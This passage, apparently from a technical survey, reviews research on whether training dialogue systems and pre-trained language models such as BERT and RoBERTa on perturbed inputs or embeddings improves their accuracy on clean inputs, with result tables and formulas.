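Unlabelled data may reduce or prevent the loss of accuracy on clean inputs. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels extra inputs, and a second model then trains on clean and perturbed versions of all the inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this never raises the clean error for linear regression with noiseless answers and unlimited unlabelled inputs. On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 photographs raised the clean accuracy of worst-case training from 87.3% to 91.8%. However, ordinary self-training with the same photographs reached 96.4%, so perturbing the inputs still lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

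Liu and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data may also explain why adversarial training helped BERT, which learns from unlabelled text. They also suggest that perturbed embeddings stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do, but they tested neither idea.

### Learning to ignore too much

A model can become so insensitive that it ignores changes that matter, a problem called over-stability in dialogue research. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem on MNIST's images of handwritten digits, where changing about 25 of the 784 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. They made such changes and kept the images that most people gave a new label. An ordinary network gave the new label to 80% of these images, while five networks built to withstand perturbations gave it to between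 27% and 58%.

All six networks scored 99% on the unaltered digits used for comparison. Clean accuracy didn't reveal the problem because images on the border between two digits are rare in a tidy collection. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such collections contain shortcuts. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small perturbations hardly change it, but it doesn't define an 8.

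The evidence is limited to handwritten digits because no other image task had models that could withstand large perturbations. But the cause the paper identifies, a poor match between the size of a change and its importance, is if anything worse in text. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, yet it is the same size of edit as deleting "the", which rarely changes the meaning. The paper also proves that a distance measure that always matched human judgement would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

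A higher clean score does not rule out over-stability. If few test messages depend on a "not", a dialogue model can learn to ignore the word while barely lowering its Activity F1. It would then give bad advice to users whose messages do depend on it. Niu and Bansal leave "not" in place during Stopword Dropout, which guards against the most obvious version of this problem.

Well-chosen edits can also reduce the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts to worst-case training made the networks agree with people more often, because the shortcuts worked less well. The networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

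### When to expect a gain

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | A clean gain is most likely if | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise as a penalty | the model overfits and the noise is mild | the gain shrinks and, if the noise stays the same, becomes a loss |
| Learned invariance | the edits keep the meaning, and ignoring them makes the task simpler | the gain shrinks towards zero |
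| Natural errors | the test inputs contain similar errors that are too rare in training | the gain lasts only if the training data remain cleaner than the test data |
| Loss of weak but useful features | data are scarce, or the perturbations are too weak to overturn those features | a gain becomes a loss |
| A more complex function to learn | data are plentiful | a loss shrinks and may become a gain |

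The 2018 results are consistent with the preference for mild edits that keep the meaning. But Niu and Bansal used only one size of training set, so their results can't show whether training on perturbed inputs works by penalizing overfitting or by teaching the model invariance.

Training VHRED on 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 conversations, with and without Random Swap, would be more informative. If the gain from Random Swap shrank steadily as the training set grew, the explanation would probably be overfitting or learned invariance. To distinguish between the two, a researcher could tune an ordinary penalty on VHRED's weights using clean validation conversations. If the penalty raised the clean score as much as Random Swap did, developers could get the same benefit without editing any messages.

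## Does the gain appear in other dialogue systems and tasks?

Some other dialogue systems also did better on clean inputs after training on perturbed ones, but the gains were less consistent than in the Ubuntu experiments. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers reported improvements for chatbots, a negotiating program and some programs that track what a customer wants. Programs that label a user's request mostly performed about the same or slightly worse. All of these systems predate today's chat models.

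### Models that already react too little

Niu and Bansal's Should-Not-Change training teaches a model to keep its reply the same despite an edit, which makes sense if the model reacts too much to edits. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?* that many models react too little. They trained two recurrent models and a small transformer (the design that current chat models use) on four conversation datasets, then altered the conversation histories in ten ways, at test time only. Some changes affected whole messages, such as shuffling their order or dropping the last one. Others affected the words inside every message, such as reversing their order or deleting all the nouns.

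For each change, they measured how much the model's perplexity rose on the reply a person had given. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it had to choose among 30 equally likely ones. These are some of the results on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations:

| Change to the history | Recurrent model with attention | Transformer |
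|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Words shuffled within each message | +2.82 | +0.15 |
| Words reversed within each message | +3.29 | +0.26 |
| Order of messages shuffled | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Last message dropped | +4.84 | +2.43 |
| All nouns deleted | +2.22 | +2.60 |

The transformer made almost no use of word order. Sankar and colleagues conclude that both designs are insensitive to most of the changes, but the recurrent models are more sensitive than the transformer. Perplexity is an average per word, so small rises add up over a reply. After word shuffling, a typical ten-word reply becomes about 60% less probable for the recurrent model and only 5% less probable for the transformer. In artificial restaurant-booking conversations, shuffling the messages raised the same recurrent model's perplexity from 1.06 to about 42, and the transformer's only from 1.07 to 1.45.

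The study also included the mutual-friend game, in which DynoNet had made little use of words other than the entities. In this game, deleting all nouns raised the attention model's perplexity by 3.28, while deleting all verbs raised it by only 0.15.

A model that ignores word order cannot distinguish "Windows sees the drive but Ubuntu doesn't" from "Ubuntu sees the drive but Windows doesn't", although the two problems need different advice. Such a model is over-stable before any adversarial training. Training it on shuffled words would be the wrong remedy, because it has little sensitivity to word order to lose and the training would not teach it to use word order.

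This makes it doubtful that the same training would suit every model design. It doesn't undermine the result for VHRED, because VHRED is recurrent and Random Swap moves far fewer words than a full shuffle.

### Rewarding a model for noticing the change

In *Learning from Perturbations*, Zhou, Li and Li (2021) reversed the usual method with inverse adversarial training, which makes a reply less probable after a perturbed history than after the original one. They used most of Sankar and colleagues' perturbations and added two, one that replaces 30% of the messages with random ones and one that does the same to 30% of the words.

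For an original history *X*, a perturbed history *X′* and a reply *Y*, the reward is

$$R=\log P(Y\mid X)-\log P(Y\mid X')$$

and the penalty, with a margin *M*, is

$$Q=\min(0,\;R-M)$$

The training program adjusts the parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_Y\Bigl[R\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(Y\mid X)+Q\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(Y\mid X')\Bigr]$$

The first term raises the probability of a reply given the original history, and raises it more when the reply depends more on that history. The second term lowers the reply's probability given the perturbed history, unless the gap already exceeds the margin.

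Suppose a specific reply has a probability of 0.001 after the original history and 0.0001 after the perturbed one. Its reward is about 2.3, which is above a margin of 1, so it has no penalty. "I don't know" might have a probability of 0.1 after both. Its reward is then 0 and its penalty is −1, so training makes that reply less probable after the perturbed history.

The penalty resembles Niu and Bansal's max-margin loss for Should-Change edits, but Zhou and colleagues also apply it to shuffled words. Niu and Bansal instead train the model to keep its reply when words are swapped. Both choices could be right, because a message with one swapped pair is usually readable and a fully shuffled one often isn't.

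Zhou and colleagues first trained a transformer on DailyDialog until its perplexity on validation conversations stopped falling. They then switched to inverse adversarial training, alternating between human replies and the model's own. Twenty graduate students exchanged 50 messages with each system and rated it from 1 to 5. The students' messages were unaltered, so the ratings reflect performance on clean inputs. Consistency with the conversation rose from 2.69 to 3.05, diversity from 3.05 to 3.34 and fluency from 2.83 to 3.02, all significant at the 5% level. The judges agreed well, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

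A further set of ratings shows the effect of removing parts of the method:

| Version | Fluency | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.86 | 3.02 | 3.36 |
| Without the reward | 2.74 | 2.88 | 3.12 |
| Without the penalty | 2.88 | 2.82 | 3.26 |
| Without changes to whole messages | 2.82 | 2.71 | 3.23 |
| Without changes to words | 2.85 | 2.84 | 3.28 |
| Without human replies | 2.68 | 2.91 | 3.34 |
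| Without the model's own replies | 2.91 | 2.98 | 3.31 |

Fluency for the full method is 2.86 here and 3.02 in the main comparison. That difference is almost as large as the reported gain in fluency, so the gain may be noise. The gain in consistency is better supported. It nearly disappears without the changes to whole messages, which suggests that perturbing words alone barely improved consistency.

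Longer training is less likely to explain the gain here than for VHRED, because ordinary training had already stopped helping. The comparison still lacks a model that continued ordinary training for the same time, and one trained conventionally to give the same reply after a perturbed history. The baseline labelled "AL", for adversarial learning, scored no better than ordinary training, but it uses Li, Monroe and colleagues' discriminator method, which does not perturb the history. The study therefore supports learning from perturbations, but with an objective opposite to the one behind most of the Ubuntu gains.

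### Learning which examples to edit

Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Data Manipulation*, kept the conventional aim but let a second network decide which training examples to edit and how much each should count. For the examples it selects, BERT replaces about 15% of the words, and translation programs produce paraphrases by translating sentences into German or Russian and back. The network then gives every example a weight *w*, and the dialogue model minimises

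$$L=-\sum_j w_j\log P(y_j\mid x_j)$$

After each update of the dialogue model, the program adjusts the second network to make the replies in separate validation conversations more probable. The method therefore searches for changes that help on clean inputs, as Niu and Bansal's controller does. Because it applies to whole training examples, its edits may also alter the replies, unlike those in the Ubuntu training.

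The researchers tested three designs, each on about 55,000 message-reply pairs from DailyDialog and 64,000 from film subtitles. BLEU on clean inputs rose in all six combinations of design and dataset. On DailyDialog, it rose from 0.22 to 0.36 for a recurrent model and from 0.23 to 0.42 for a transformer. These scores are out of 100, so the replies still shared very little wording with the reference replies.

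The human judgements are more persuasive. Three graduate students compared replies to 100 clean messages from two recurrent models, one trained on edited data and the other trained normally. The model trained on edited data won 45 comparisons, lost 13 and tied 42. A sign test gives a p-value below 0.0001, much stronger evidence of a preference than Niu and Bansal obtained for any of their models. The students' agreement was moderate (kappa 0.51), and any disagreement counted as a tie.

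The edits seem to matter more than the weights. In an ablation on DailyDialog, removing the edits cut BLEU from 0.36 to 0.20 and the share of distinct words in the replies from 2.05% to 1.15%. Removing the weights cut that share only to 1.82% and raised BLEU to 0.51. Paraphrasing and word replacement each helped the recurrent model when used alone, and paraphrasing did slightly better on most measures.

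It is less clear that perturbation itself caused the improvement. BERT and the translation programs were trained on large amounts of other text, so their edits, unlike Random Swap's, could introduce words and phrasing absent from the dialogue model's training data.

The study also offers rare evidence on how the amount of training data affects the gain. With half the data, the method raised one measure of similarity to the reference reply by 1.69 points, compared with 0.27 with the full set. BLEU rose less with half the data (0.08) than with the full set (0.13). Only the first result fits the idea that perturbations help mainly when data are scarce.

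### Recognising what a user wants

Task-oriented systems help with jobs such as booking a table or setting an alarm. Many first identify the user's intent and then the details, called slots. In "wake me at seven", the intent is to set an alarm and "seven" fills the time slot. Unlike chat, these tasks have a single correct answer.

Einolghozati, Mohit and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems*, trained a recurrent model on 25,000 requests about alarms and the weather, and added up to five back-translated paraphrases of each. They counted a request as correct only if the intent and all the slots were right. Clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.8% with paraphrases made through either Spanish or Czech, and to 86.4% with both. With about 7,000 test requests, the 0.3-point fall could easily be chance. On difficult paraphrases, average accuracy rose from 29%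 to about 40%.

They also tried adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the model for giving a sentence and its paraphrase different label scores. Accuracy on clean inputs fell to 84.7%, and to between 82.9% and 83.8% when they combined the penalty with other methods. A similar penalty had helped BERT in Liu, Cheng and colleagues' tests. The paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop here, because pairing different unaltered sentences that had the same labels reduced accuracy almost as much, to 84.9%.

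In *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021) trained BERT on two collections of requests, adding up to seven kinds of noise to the training data, one at a time. They averaged results over three runs with different seeds. On clean requests about air travel, intent accuracy was 97.9% without noise in training and between 97.2% and 97.9% with it. The slot labeling score on these requests was 94.5 without noise in training and between 93.1 and 94.8 with it.

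Synonyms did best there because they weaken an accidental association in the data. A model trained on the air-travel requests learns that "flight" signals a question about flights and "plane" a question about aircraft, though people use both words for either. On the other collection, which has a more varied vocabulary, synonyms gave no such benefit. Every kind of noise lowered the slot score there, and back-translation lowered it most, from 97.0 to 94.3. Back-translation can change a name or title, and the program labels only the values it can still match, so some of the labels were probably wrong.

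In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) tested five models on two datasets, Frames (1,095 training conversations) and MultiWOZ (8,438). They trained the models on inputs altered with a mix of word edits, paraphrases, speech-recognition errors and hesitations such as "um". The table shows F1 on clean inputs before and after this training, averaged over five runs.

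| Model | Pre-trained on other text? | Frames | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | No | 74.15 → 75.78 | 91.33 → 91.39 |
| CopyNet | No | 67.84 → 69.35 | 90.97 → 90.49 |
| BERT | Yes | 78.82 → 78.21 | 93.40 → 93.32 |
| ToD-BERT | Yes | 80.61 → 80.37 | 93.28 → 93.29 |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 78.78 → 79.15 | 91.53 → 91.59 |

Both clear gains are on the small collection, for models that were not pre-trained, as one would expect if perturbed data mainly reduce overfitting. However, some of the gain could come from longer training, because every model trained on the original data before training further on the augmented set.

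The word edits include random swaps, insertions, deletions, synonyms and new slot values. Leaving all of them out of the training mixture lowered clean F1 on MultiWOZ by only about 0.1 points for both MILU and BERT.

The same study offers some support for Niu and Bansal's explanation that perturbed training helps with natural errors. People spoke 240 requests in their own words, and a speech recogniser turned them into text. On these inputs, perturbed training raised MILU's score from 63.55 to 66.77 and BERT's from 65.22 to 69.12, but it hardly changed either model's score on the clean MultiWOZ test. The same recogniser had produced the speech errors in the training data, which may have made the gains larger than they would be elsewhere.

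### Keeping track of a request

A dialogue state tracker keeps a list of everything the user has asked for so far, such as British food, a central location and a time of 18:00. The usual metric, joint goal accuracy, is the percentage of turns at which the whole list is correct.

*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) created new training messages for such trackers by changing the request itself. A program adds, drops or replaces requirements, and a language model writes a message that expresses the new list. Training on these messages raised the best tracker's accuracy on the original MultiWOZ test by 1.3 points.

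Another group repeated the comparison in *Controllable User Dialogue Act Augmentation for Dialogue State Tracking* (2022), along with a simpler method that only substitutes values, for instance "Chinese" for "British":

| Tracker | Original data | Values substituted | CoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 57.72 | 59.48 | 60.46 |
| SimpleTOD | 49.19 | 50.50 | 50.25 |
| TRADE | 44.08 | 43.76 | 43.53 |

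Two of the three trackers gained and the other, TRADE, lost slightly. TRADE is the only one that doesn't build on a pre-trained language model. The pattern on Frames was the reverse.

Unlike the edits in the Ubuntu experiments, these edits come with new correct answers. When the message changes from British to Chinese food, the program updates the answer to match, so the tracker gets new, correctly labelled examples and has to respond to the change. Niu and Bansal could not supply new answers for their Should-Change edits because they had no human reply to the altered message.

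Evidence for end-to-end systems, which both track the request and write the reply, is more limited. In *RADDLE*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned such systems on only 50 conversations per subject and tested them on reworded messages. Typing errors cut the best system's tracking accuracy from 53% to 23%. The researchers didn't train any system on reworded messages, and mention adversarial training only as a possible remedy. In a later version of the paper, Peng and Li (2021) propose such training to make systems more robust to noisy inputs.

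### Practising against a hostile negotiator

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems* (Cheng, Wei and Hsieh, 2019) studied a negotiation game in which two programs chat to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each program has its own private values for the items and can earn up to 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

Adversarial training here changes the partner instead of editing messages. One program, the adversary, learns to score as far above the target program as possible, and the target learns to resist:

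$$\min_{\theta_{\text{target}}}\;\max_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}\;\bigl(S_{\text{adv}}-S_{\text{target}}\bigr)$$

*S* is a program's score. The two take turns updating their parameters, much as in worst-case training.

The nearest equivalent of a clean input is an ordinary partner. After adversarial training, the target's average score against an ordinary partner rose from 5.00 to 6.64, and the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 76.4% to 91.8%. The partner's average score also rose, from 5.05 to 6.51.

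Much of the target's gain came from reaching agreement more often. Before adversarial training, it averaged about 6.55 points in games that ended in agreement (5.00/0.764). At that rate, agreeing in 91.8% of games would have given it an average of 6.01 points across all games. The remaining 0.63 points of the gain came from better deals. Both sides can get better deals because they value the items differently.

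Cheng and colleagues did not give the original program the same amount of extra practice against ordinary partners, so practice alone might explain some of the improvement. No people negotiated with the trained programs or judged their messages, and a program can score well in this game even if its messages are odd or ungrammatical.

### How the results compare

The table gives the change in performance on clean inputs reported for each method. "Judged" means that people rated the system's replies rather than checked the training data.

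| Study and task | Perturbation in training | Change on clean inputs | Judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: chat | Scrambled, shortened or replaced histories, with the opposite objective | Consistency +0.36, diversity +0.29, fluency +0.19 on a five-point scale | Yes |
| Cai and colleagues: chat | Replaced words and paraphrases, with learned weights | 45 wins, 13 losses, 42 ties | Yes |
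| Einolghozati and colleagues: intents and slots | Paraphrases | −0.3 to −0.7 points; −2.4 to −4.2 with adversarial logit pairing | No |
| Sengupta and colleagues: intents and slots | Seven kinds of noise, one at a time | Intents −0.7 to +0.4 points; slots −2.7 to +0.3 | No |
| Liu, Takanobu and colleagues: intents and slots | Word edits, paraphrases, speech errors and hesitations | −0.6 to +1.6 points | No |
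| Li, Yavuz and colleagues: state tracking | Changed requests with new labels | +1.3 points for the best tracker; −0.6 to +2.7 when another group tested three | No |
| Cheng and colleagues: negotiation | A hostile partner | +1.64 points out of 10 | No |

The chatbots had more room to improve than BERT. BERT already identified about 98% of intents correctly, so it could gain at most about two points, while the chatbots started near the middle of their rating scale. Chat data also contain more incidental patterns that a model can overfit, since each message is paired with only one of many possible replies.

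The two chat studies are closest to Niu and Bansal's task, but neither repeats their experiment. One trains the model to react to scrambled words, and the other uses edits from large pre-trained models. A closer test would be to train two copies of a chatbot for equally long on another collection of conversations, one on messages altered with Random Swap and the other on unaltered messages, both with the original replies.

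## Does the gain persist in pre-trained models of language understanding?

The gain has largely persisted when researchers perturb a pre-trained model's embeddings, but not when they edit the words in its input. Between 2016 and 2020, several groups reported better scores on clean inputs after training on slightly altered embeddings. Training on word substitutions chosen to fool the model has more often lowered clean accuracy, and random word edits have made almost no difference to the better pre-trained models.

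Pre-training means training a model on a large amount of ordinary text, for example by having it guess hidden words. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on labelled examples of one task. BERT is one such model, and RoBERTa has the same design but learned from about ten times as much text. In most of the tasks below, the model assigns a label, such as whether a film review is positive, so the results are only indirect evidence about dialogue.

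### How to perturb an embedding

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes how Mądry and colleagues' worst-case procedure works on embeddings. The program adds a small random perturbation δ to the input's word embeddings *x*, moves δ several times in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and then updates the model's weights. Whenever δ becomes longer than a set limit ε, the program shrinks it back to length ε, a step called projection.

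Each move, including the projection, is

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right),\qquad g_t=\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)$$

where α is the distance moved and Π is the projection. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, ε is 0.8, and δ starts at (0.6, 0.3). If the loss rises fastest in the direction (0, 1) and α is 0.5, δ moves to (0.6, 0.8). That has length 1, so the program shrinks it to (0.48, 0.64).

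The ordinary version updates the weights using only the final δ, while FreeLB also uses the earlier ones. Computing the weight changes at each step takes almost no extra work, so FreeLB averages them and applies the average in a single update. With three steps, the model trains on three perturbed versions of each example instead of one.

A perturbed embedding normally doesn't correspond to a real word, so no user could type it. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) therefore proposed training on such embeddings purely as regularisation, not as a defence against hostile inputs, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*.

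### Gains on clean inputs

Miyato and colleagues used a pre-trained recurrent network to compare worst-case perturbations with random ones on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. They also tried virtual adversarial training, which looks for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction and penalises that change. This method needs no labels, so the model can also learn from unlabelled reviews.

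| Perturbation in training | Reviews used | Error on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | Labelled | 7.39% |
| Random | Labelled | 7.20% |
| Worst-case | Labelled | 6.21% |
| Random | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91% |

Worst-case training corrected predictions on about 295 of the 25,000 test reviews, far more than random variation in the choice of reviews would explain. All the methods used the same number of training steps, although an adversarial step takes longer to compute.

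Random noise helped much less because it rarely points in a harmful direction. An average IMDB review has 239 words, each embedded as 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 numbers. A random change to them typically moves only about 1/250 as far in the direction that raises the loss as a worst-case change of the same size.

The training also improved the embeddings. Pre-training had given "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, and "bad" was the third-closest word to "good". After worst-case training, it was the nineteenth-closest. Words with opposite meanings have to move apart so that a small change to an embedding doesn't reverse the verdict on a film.

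The method can also increase error. On short snippets from the Rotten Tomatoes website, worst-case training cut the error from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled reviews, which far outnumbered the labelled snippets, led the model to give consistent answers at the expense of correct ones.

Zhu and colleagues brought the method to BERT and RoBERTa, applying it only during fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tests, BERT's overall score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. The 88.8 comes from seven models combined for each task. Results for single RoBERTa models on the development sets, which give the median of five runs with FreeLB, are easier to interpret:

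| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 3,700 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 67.6 | 71.1 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 67,000 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 108,000 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
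| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 364,000 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from or contradict another? | 393,000 | 90.2 | 90.6 |

All eight scores rose, and the four tasks with the least training data had the four largest gains. We would expect this if the perturbations mainly reduce overfitting, though the tasks use different metrics. The gain on CoLA is unlikely to be luck, since the standard deviation between runs was only about 1. The gain on RTE is less certain, because 2.5 points is only seven of the 277 sentence pairs in its development set.

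A second group, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), later trained these models itself. *Adversarial GLUE* reports an average of 91.44 on five clean GLUE tasks for RoBERTa and 92.28 with FreeLB. QQP is scored differently in the two averages, and using accuracy for both reduces the gain from 0.84 to about 0.6. SMART, a related method that perturbs embeddings, raised RoBERTa's average to 92.62 but left BERT's almost unchanged (85.76 without it and 85.70 with it). The group searched for the best settings for FreeLB and SMART but used fixed settings for ordinary RoBERTa, so tuning may account for some of these gains.

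The strongest evidence comes from ALUM, the method of Liu and colleagues, because of the longer-trained BERT they used as a control. They perturbed embeddings during the second half of pre-training, then fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Two further tests also favoured ALUM:

| Test | Standard BERT | BERT with longer pre-training | BERT with ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
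| Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), F1 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |

Longer training explains a little over a third of each gain. For the large version of RoBERTa, additional standard pre-training hardly changed the MNLI score (90.2 to 90.3), while ALUM raised it to 90.9. However, RoBERTa's score on STS-B fell slightly with ALUM, from 92.4 to 92.1.

### The contrast with image models

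The same kind of training usually lowers image models' accuracy on clean inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained a medium-sized network only on worst-case versions of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

They then found a way to make perturbed images raise accuracy instead of lowering it. Their networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network by their average and spread across the current batch of images. Clean and perturbed images have different averages, so statistics from a mixed batch suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds but normalises them separately, and uses only the clean images' statistics in testing. It raised the accuracy of a large network from 84.5% to 85.2%.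 Smaller networks gained at most 0.4 points, which suggests that the perturbations mainly prevented overfitting.

BERT normalises each example separately, so it avoids this problem. That may be one reason embedding perturbations helped it without any special arrangement.

### Comparing words with embeddings

Altinisik and colleagues directly compared the different kinds of training on a small version of BERT that classifies film reviews. They used long reviews from IMDB and short snippets from MR, and trained all the models for four epochs.

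| Training | Clean accuracy, MR | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Training time, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.27 | 93.49 | 1.3 hours |
| Word substitutions chosen to fool the model (three methods) | 83.58–84.61 | 92.59–92.70 | 25–27 hours |
| Rewording not aimed at the model (two methods) | 84.96–85.24 | 93.44–93.49 | 1.9–3.5 hours |
| Worst-case embedding perturbations | 86.59 | 93.80 | 2.6 hours |

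Training with word substitutions lowered accuracy on both sets of reviews and took about twenty times as long as normal training, because it requires searching through possible substitutions for every example. Rewording the reviews, for instance by translating them into another language and back, changed clean accuracy very little. Only worst-case embedding perturbations raised clean accuracy on both sets.

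The losses are better established than the gains. On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, word substitutions led to about 200 to 225 more mistakes, while embedding perturbations led to about 78 fewer. If the MR test set has 1,066 snippets, as in Miyato and colleagues' version, the gain there is only 14 more snippets classified correctly. The scores come without any measure of how much they vary between runs.

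A second embedding method penalised differences between the model's predictions for clean and perturbed reviews. It raised accuracy on MR to 86.49 but lowered it on IMDB to 93.24. A model trained with this method on MR snippets had an accuracy of 81.80 on Yelp business reviews, compared with 87.06 after normal training. Perturbing embeddings therefore does not always improve accuracy, even within one study.

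The worst-case embedding method did not make BERT much harder to fool with substituted words. Four types of attack on the IMDB model succeeded 63.8% of the time on average after normal training and 66.2% after embedding training. All three word-substitution methods brought that average below 60%. Resistance to misleading words therefore explains the gain on clean inputs poorly, and regularisation explains it better.

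Altinisik and colleagues also describe themselves as "the first to report" a gain on clean inputs from perturbing the embeddings in language models. But Miyato and colleagues had reported one in 2016, and Zhu and colleagues had extended the result to BERT and RoBERTa in 2019.

### Do the substitutions change the meaning?

Altinisik and colleagues blame the losses on substitutions that change what a review means. The search replaces one word at a time with a similar one, which can miss the context, and training then keeps a label that may no longer be right. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give the example of "race" and "competition", which can be synonyms, but not in "the whole race of human kind".

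*Adversarial GLUE* offers weaker support for this explanation than it first appears to. Wang and colleagues generated altered test examples with a range of published attack methods and concluded that around 90% were invalid or ambiguous. But that figure includes examples they rejected for other reasons. They kept an example only if it fooled three different models and, for word-level attacks, changed no more than 15% of the words. On film reviews, these two rules alone removed 78% of the word-level attacks before anyone had judged their meaning.

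Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining example. Wang and colleagues kept an example only if at least four workers agreed on a label and it matched the original. Based on the published percentages, the workers rejected 53% to 71% of the word-level attacks they saw, depending on the task. In 18% to 31% of cases, at least four workers agreed on a different label, which is the clearest sign that the meaning had changed. In the other rejected cases, too few workers agreed.

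These figures are below 90% but still high enough to do damage if they apply to training data. They may overstate the problem, because an example that fools three models is more likely than most to confuse people too. The kind of edit also matters. On film reviews, the workers rejected about 22% of attacks that used typing errors, but between 50% and 65% of those that used other word-level changes. Readers can usually still tell what a misspelt word means, whereas a wrong synonym can change the meaning without looking like an error.

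Wrong labels may not be the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues tested A2T, one of the same substitution methods, on MNLI. Clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 84.4% for BERT but fell from 87.7% to 87.0% for RoBERTa. The rise is small enough to be chance, but word substitutions don't always cause a clear loss. A direct test would be to have people relabel the altered training reviews, remove the reviews whose meaning had changed, and check whether clean accuracy recovered.

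### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training against over-sensitivity makes over-stability worse. Building on Niu and Bansal's distinction, they used synonyms as Should-Not-Change edits and antonyms as Should-Change edits. A synonym attack succeeds if the model wrongly changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its answer after one word is replaced with its opposite.

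Their method, balanced adversarial training, handles both kinds of edit in one loss. The model represents a whole input as a list of numbers, and *d* measures how far apart two such lists are. With *x* for the original input, *x*_syn for a version with synonyms and *x*_ant for a version with an antonym, the more successful form adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;d(x,x_{\text{syn}})+m-d(x,x_{\text{ant}})\bigr)$$

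The penalty is zero when the antonym version is farther from the original than the synonym version by at least the margin *m*. With a margin of 1 and distances of 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.3 for the antonym version, the penalty is 0.8. Reducing the penalty during training pulls the synonym version closer to the original and pushes the antonym version away.

| Training on MNLI | BERT, clean accuracy | RoBERTa, clean accuracy | Successful synonym attacks on BERT | Successful antonym attacks on BERT |
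|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0 | 87.7 | 37% | 57% |
| Random synonyms | 83.8 | 86.2 | 11% | 63% |
| Synonyms chosen to fool the model (A2T) | 84.4 | 87.0 | 22% | 57% |
| Balanced | 84.7 | 87.4 | 26% | 34% |

Training BERT on random synonyms barely changed its clean accuracy. It made the model much more resistant to synonym attacks but slightly worse at detecting antonyms. Balanced training improved resistance to both kinds of attack.

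In pre-trained models, this form of balanced training mostly preserved clean accuracy without raising it, much as Should-Change edits did for VHRED. Chen and colleagues compared it with normal training in six combinations of model and dataset. Clean accuracy rose in two and fell in four, and every change except BERT's gain on MNLI was 0.3 points or less. The tuning results they published are also for BERT on MNLI, so careful tuning may have contributed to that gain.

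### Does pre-training make word edits unnecessary?

Niu and Bansal's models had no pre-training, so their gains might come from variety that pre-training already supplies. *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (Longpre, Wang and DuBois, 2020) tested this idea on six classification datasets, using two kinds of edit that don't target the model's weaknesses. One was translation into German and back. The other, Easy Data Augmentation, combines synonym replacement with random swaps, insertions and deletions, so it includes something close to Random Swap.

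They tried the same number of settings for each kind of training. They trained each model with 20 random seeds and averaged the test scores of the ten runs that did best on validation data. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in points, from whichever kind of edit helped more. The figures for models without pre-training come from an earlier study of Easy Data Augmentation that used a similar set-up and some of the same datasets.

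| Model | Pre-trained? | 500 training examples | 2,000 examples | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | No | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | No | +2.1 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| BERT | Yes | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | Yes | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

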